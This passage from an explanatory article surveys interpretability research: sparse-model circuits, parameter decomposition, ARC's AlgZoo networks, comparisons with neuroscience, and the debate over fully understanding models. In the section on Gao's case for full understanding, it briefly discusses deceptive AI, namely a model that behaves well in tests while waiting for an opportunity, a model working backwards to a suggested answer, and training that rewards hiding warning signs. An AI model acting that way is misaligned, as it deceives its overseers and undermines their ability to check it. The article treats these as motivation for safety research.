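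As an invented example, suppose there are 20 tokens, and the head gives the opening mark a score of 5 and every other token a score of 0. The mark then receives e⁵ / (e⁵ + 19), or 89%, of the head's attention. If the signal there is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single mark, the head writes +0.89 or −0.89, and the model closes the string with the matching mark.

The researchers could better test their understanding on a circuit for closing lists. The model must write one closing bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Two open brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but the same two brackets in 100 tokens give only 0.02. If the threshold were 0.05, the model would get the short list right and the long one wrong.

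Gao and colleagues predicted that long nested lists would fool the model, and they did. Adding unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list produced the opposite mistake. Long nested lists also fooled ordinary models of similar ability. These results are about as good as evidence for an explanation gets in this field, because nobody had designed the explanation to fit those failures.

The researchers still chose the tasks first, though, and only then looked for the nodes in each circuit. They also considered whether someone could find the same circuits just by following connections. They were optimistic about the circuit for closing strings, whose main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, 9 of which the circuit uses. The channels for counting brackets have 283 connections, and the researchers thought this circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the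 task.

A later project comes closer to a general map. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain weights one at a time, and finds that this works for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in ordinary models. The map is still incomplete, and Leo Gao himself says that neurons and connections picked at random are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits.

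### Smaller circuits at a high price

The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicts code equally well. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao also compares them with the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, whose 26 heads have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total. He says a sparse model can do something roughly as complex with half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trained its models to be readable, while Wang's team had to study GPT-2 small as it was.

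Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is because AI chips get their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form blocks. Gao and colleagues see this as a basic limit and don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. More encouragingly, making a model wider without adding nonzero weights made it both more capable and easier to interpret.

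To learn about ordinary models, the researchers tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one. Bridges translate activations between the two in both directions at each layer, and the sparse model is trained to preserve the ordinary model's predictions when it performs part of the computation. The researchers then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single mark where it should have written a double one. A similar change to a signal for whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

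These results are preliminary and concern a four-layer model. For frontier models, Gao and colleagues suggest building bridges only for a narrow but important subject such as deception. That would take less computation, but someone would first have to choose the subject and collect text about it, as in any task-first study.

### Splitting the weights of an ordinary model

Parameter decomposition splits up the weights of a model already trained in the usual way, whereas feature dictionaries split up the activations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced the version that current work builds on. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended it to a small but complete language model. Most of the core team works at the company Goodfire.

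They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple parts:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ

For an input x, each part computes how much of the direction v is in x and outputs that much of the direction u. If x contains none of v, the part outputs nothing, so removing it wouldn't change the matrix's output for that input. Δ is the difference between the matrix and the sum of the parts. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

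For each token, a helper network estimates how important each part is, as a number g between 0 and 1. Training multiplies each part by a number m between g and 1 and checks whether the model's output stays the same. A part with g = 1 always stays whole, while a part with g = 0 may be kept, weakened or removed. The loss is a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial error | changes in the output when a search chooses the most damaging values of m |
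| Random error | changes in the output when the values of m are random |
| Importance | needing many parts for a token |
| Frequency | parts that are needed on many tokens |
| Remainder | a large Δ |

The adversarial search is the main addition to the earlier method. Suppose one part adds 5 to some number and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant parts together would not detect either. But removing only one changes the number by 5. The search would find this, and the method would have to count both as important. This matters because the model may use one without the other on a different input.

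### One pronoun, 150 parts

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They allowed for 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 were used, with an average of 205 needed at each token. Many of the parts have recognisable roles. For instance, one responds to "it" and another to words like "and" and "but".

One pair of parts in the attention layers makes the model attend to recent tokens in several attention heads at once. Removing that pair's contribution destroyed this behaviour in every head that had clearly shown it. Researchers who describe a model head by head, as Wang's team did, would have to find several partial mechanisms and notice that they form a single mechanism.

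The method also seems to avoid feature splitting. When the researchers increased the number of available parts eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (they counted differently in this test). Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all of their extra capacity. This is the best evidence so far that a catalogue's length could be determined by the network instead of chosen by the person building it, though the evidence comes from small models.

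The parts don't yet reproduce the model well. With only the important ones switched on, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 8% to 12% of its training. A long enough adversarial search can also still break the decomposition. The measure of how far the model's predictions had moved was 0.8 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues think some weakness of this kind is acceptable, but they describe the result at 160 steps as "clearly not at all robust".

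After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers searched for a small set of parts that produces this answer and found six. Four carry the information that a princess is female to the next word, and two detect the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. With only these six parts, the probability rises to 0.895, so they seem to predict "her" better than the whole model does.

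That explanation is badly incomplete. When an adversarial search could switch other parts back on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A set of 150 parts withstood the search better, but the probability still dropped to 0.443. The six parts are enough to promote "her", but they leave out whatever suppresses other answers. The researchers did not try to explain all 150 parts.

They believe the same problem affects much circuit research, since most studies delete everything outside the circuit in one fixed way. Gao's circuits passed the same kind of test. The predictions about long lists are independent evidence that the explanation of bracket counting is right, but the other circuits might have to be considerably larger to pass a harsher test.

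### Networks with a few hundred weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, in January 2026. The whole list of weights fits on a few pages. Each network does a simple task. The family ARC has studied longest finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

| Numbers in the sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | Does ARC think it understands the network? |
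|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | yes |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | no |

These networks read one number at a time and update a few neurons as they go. A version of the smallest one that ARC built by hand shows how this can work. It has two neurons, p and q, which both start at zero. For each new number x:

new p = ReLU(x − p + q)

new q = ReLU(−x + p − q)

At the end, the score for the first position is p − q, and the score for the second is q − p. If the numbers are 3 and 5, p is 3 after the first step and 2 after the second, while q stays at 0. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position, which holds the second-largest number. The trained network does nearly the same thing, but its weights are slightly off, so it makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries.

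ARC's standard for an explanation is unusually strict. Researchers must be able to use the explanation to estimate the network's accuracy from its weights, without testing the network on examples. One of ARC's two ways of judging the estimate is to compare it with ordinary testing. Running the 432-parameter network on 10,000 random sequences would typically give a result within about 0.2 percentage points of the true accuracy. An estimate from the weights should be as accurate, on average, with the same amount of computation.

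The stricter measure, which ARC calls surprise accounting, adds up everything the explanation treats as a coincidence. A weight that is positive but could just as easily have been negative adds one bit. Full understanding means the total is no larger than the number of bits of selection training applied to the network. For the 10-parameter network, the total was about 40 bits, which ARC considers a plausible match.

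Checking every case, as ARC did for that network, soon becomes impractical because the number of cases can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. For the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for features instead and found some clean ones. Two of the 16 neurons, numbers 2 and 4, work together with little input from the others:

new n₂ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄)

new n₄ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 |
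|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 |

Neuron 2 stores the largest positive number before the current one, and neuron 4 stores how far the current number exceeds it. ARC found that three more neurons build on these two. It also designed a larger network on similar principles that is 99% accurate, but it could not use what it knew to estimate the trained network's accuracy. Correctly identifying what several components do and how they connect was not enough to explain how well the network works.

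Readers have made some progress since. *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model* gives a formula that fits four neurons very closely (R² = 0.992), based on the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. Most of the other neurons remained unexamined. Another reader in the same discussion found that the network seems to track positions with a spiral, where the angle shows how far along the sequence a number was. When someone asked whether this could produce an estimate of accuracy deduced from the weights, the reader posted a more detailed analysis but wasn't sure it met the request.

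ARC has had more success with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) achieves the goal in its title, but says that trained networks remain a key challenge and that handling them probably requires access to the training process. ARC has also opened a contest to improve on these estimates, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

This line of work might eventually provide assurance without a map that people can read. If a program could calculate from a model's weights how often the model would do something dangerous, nobody would need to know what each component does. ARC accepts the words "ambitious" and "mechanistic" for its approach, but is less sure about "interpretability".

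### Brains and chips with known wiring

Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*'s whole nervous system since 1986. The worm has 302 neurons, which is fewer than the number of parameters in the AlgZoo network that ARC can't explain. Biologists still can't derive its behaviour from the diagram. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded. The responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach neurons they aren't connected to.

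That failure is weak evidence about artificial networks, because researchers have the weights of these networks from the start. The worm's wiring diagram often doesn't show whether a connection excites or inhibits, and some signals don't travel through the connections.

A microprocessor is a closer comparison. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors. They had its complete wiring and could record everything while it ran three video games. They removed transistors one at a time and found some whose removal stopped only *Donkey Kong* from starting. These transistors helped carry out general operations such as addition, which all the games use, so a researcher who called them "Donkey Kong transistors" would have been wrong about their function.

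The analysis went wrong even though the data was complete. Ablation studies of language models can mislead in the same way, because a head that matters for one task may do something more general. But engineers do understand this chip, because they know how its transistors form adders and registers. So the study is a warning against using poor methods and studying the wrong parts, not evidence that complete understanding is impossible. The chip also differs from a language model in two important ways. People designed it in neat layers, and the games are stored in its memory rather than its wiring, whereas a network's weights hold what it has learned.

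A map of part of the fruit fly's visual system has been more useful. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen and colleagues built an artificial network with the measured connections between 64 types of neuron. They didn't know the properties of the individual neurons, so they estimated them by training the network to detect motion. The trained network's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

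To make these predictions, the researchers needed both the wiring and a good guess about what the circuit is for, so the result supports combining a map with a task. They found that the approach is more likely to work when neurons have few connections, which fits Gao's experience with sparse models. But AI researchers who have a model's weights can already predict its activity by running it. They lack an account of the activity that is simpler than the model itself, and the fly study didn't aim to provide one.

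### Gao's case for full understanding

Even tiny networks are hard to explain, so a full understanding of large ones may seem an odd goal. Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends that goal against the Google DeepMind team's shift to a more pragmatic approach.

He argues that understanding a model can distinguish between hypotheses that fit its behaviour equally well. For example, a model that means well and one that is only waiting for an opportunity may behave identically in every test. He compares testing from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A proper debugger, which shows the program's whole state, often reveals wrong assumptions the programmer hadn't noticed making.

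The bracket circuit supports Gao's argument. On short lists, a model that counts brackets and a model that averages them give the same answers, and the circuit showed which kind OpenAI's model was. But the researchers learned this from a small part of the model. Lindsey's group likewise needed to understand only part of Claude 3.5 Haiku to find that it was working backwards from a suggested answer. Seeing the whole network isn't always enough, since Méloux's team could not tell two procedures apart in a network with six hidden neurons. Gao's argument is a strong reason to look inside models, but it is a reason to understand all of a model only when the deciding evidence could be anywhere in it.

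Gao also expects understanding to outlast current models. If nobody knows why a safety method works, nobody will know when it is about to stop working. A commenter who agrees with him adds that training a model against a warning sign also rewards it for hiding the sign. Someone who understands what causes the sign could correct the cause instead.

Empirical results are mixed on whether knowledge about one model carries over to the next. The attack on the bracket circuit worked on ordinary models too, but the indirect-object circuit carried over only within a family of models. The same commenter calls a research programme promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Ten years is too long for anyone who expects very capable AI within five, unless AI can help early on.

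Finally, Gao responds to the complaint that ambitious research has no way to measure progress. One possible test resembles the stricter score that Bills and colleagues devised for neuron labels, which runs the model on activations predicted from the labels. Another, causal scrubbing, replaces every activation that is irrelevant according to an explanation with its value on a random input, and swaps activations that supposedly mean the same thing. Gao says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests anyone can think of, so researchers use weaker ones and have plenty of room to improve.

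These are better measures than reconstruction error because a vague explanation can't pass them. His own circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, as he and his colleagues acknowledge. But a score of zero would be expected whether the field were young or the goal impossible. Rising scores on one fixed, demanding test over several years would be more convincing. ARC's challenge could serve as that test, since it has a clear threshold and a network small enough for anyone to study.

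### Whether the explanation would fit in a person's head

One commenter on Gao's essay thinks people can never fully understand a language model, because the world is very detailed and the model learns more of that detail than a person can hold in mind. A rough calculation supports this. If each of the 12 million working features in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary had a ten-word label, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work, to read the labels once.

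In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that anyone can compress a terabyte-sized model into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They argue that complex systems often have no such summary at the level of their parts, so researchers should start from a model's larger-scale properties and work down.

The argument is weaker if much of the terabyte consists of facts. People can understand how an encyclopedia works without memorising the articles, and an account of how a model looks up capital cities doesn't have to list them. Some computations also compress very well. The bracket circuit, for example, can be described as an average and a threshold.

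But AlgZoo suggests that size isn't the main obstacle. The 432-parameter network's numbers fit on one page, its task is easy to understand, and a programmer could write a perfect solution in a few lines. Yet nobody has found a comparably short description of the network's own method, including why it fails 4.7% of the time. Either researchers lack the right concepts, or the network is a collection of approximations that can't be summarised. If the second is true of much larger models too, Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, but for a reason that has little to do with how many terabytes those models take up. Gao and colleagues admit that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

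The usual reply to both objections is that nobody has to understand everything at once. A person could study the details relevant to one question, answer it and move on, as programmers do with software too large for any of them to know completely. Attribution graphs already work this way for questions about why a model gave a particular answer.

The commenter anticipated this reply. To be certain of an answer, a person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model undermines it, which again requires accounting for all the detail. Even near certainty is hard to reach in practice, because models contain backup heads and heads that work against the right answer. Someone who settles for a reasonably reliable answer is doing what the pragmatic researchers do, so the commenter sees little reason to call it ambitious. The commenter still likes most of the projects Gao recommends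 and wants the field to pursue them.

The pronoun study illustrates the rebuttal. A person who asked why the model wrote "her" could examine six parts, find a sensible story about princesses and stop, but would miss most of what keeps the answer from changing. The study also suggests a way around the problem, because a program showed that the story was incomplete by searching the other 10,000 or so parts for combinations that would break it, and no person had to read them all. So far such searches usually break the explanation, but if one ran for a long time and failed, people could have some confidence in the explanation without holding the rest of the model in their heads.

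Another commenter, a mathematician, asked whether explanations might each hold for a small region of the possible inputs but never combine into one that covers every input. In that case, loading the model question by question would work only for the kinds of input people had thought to ask about.
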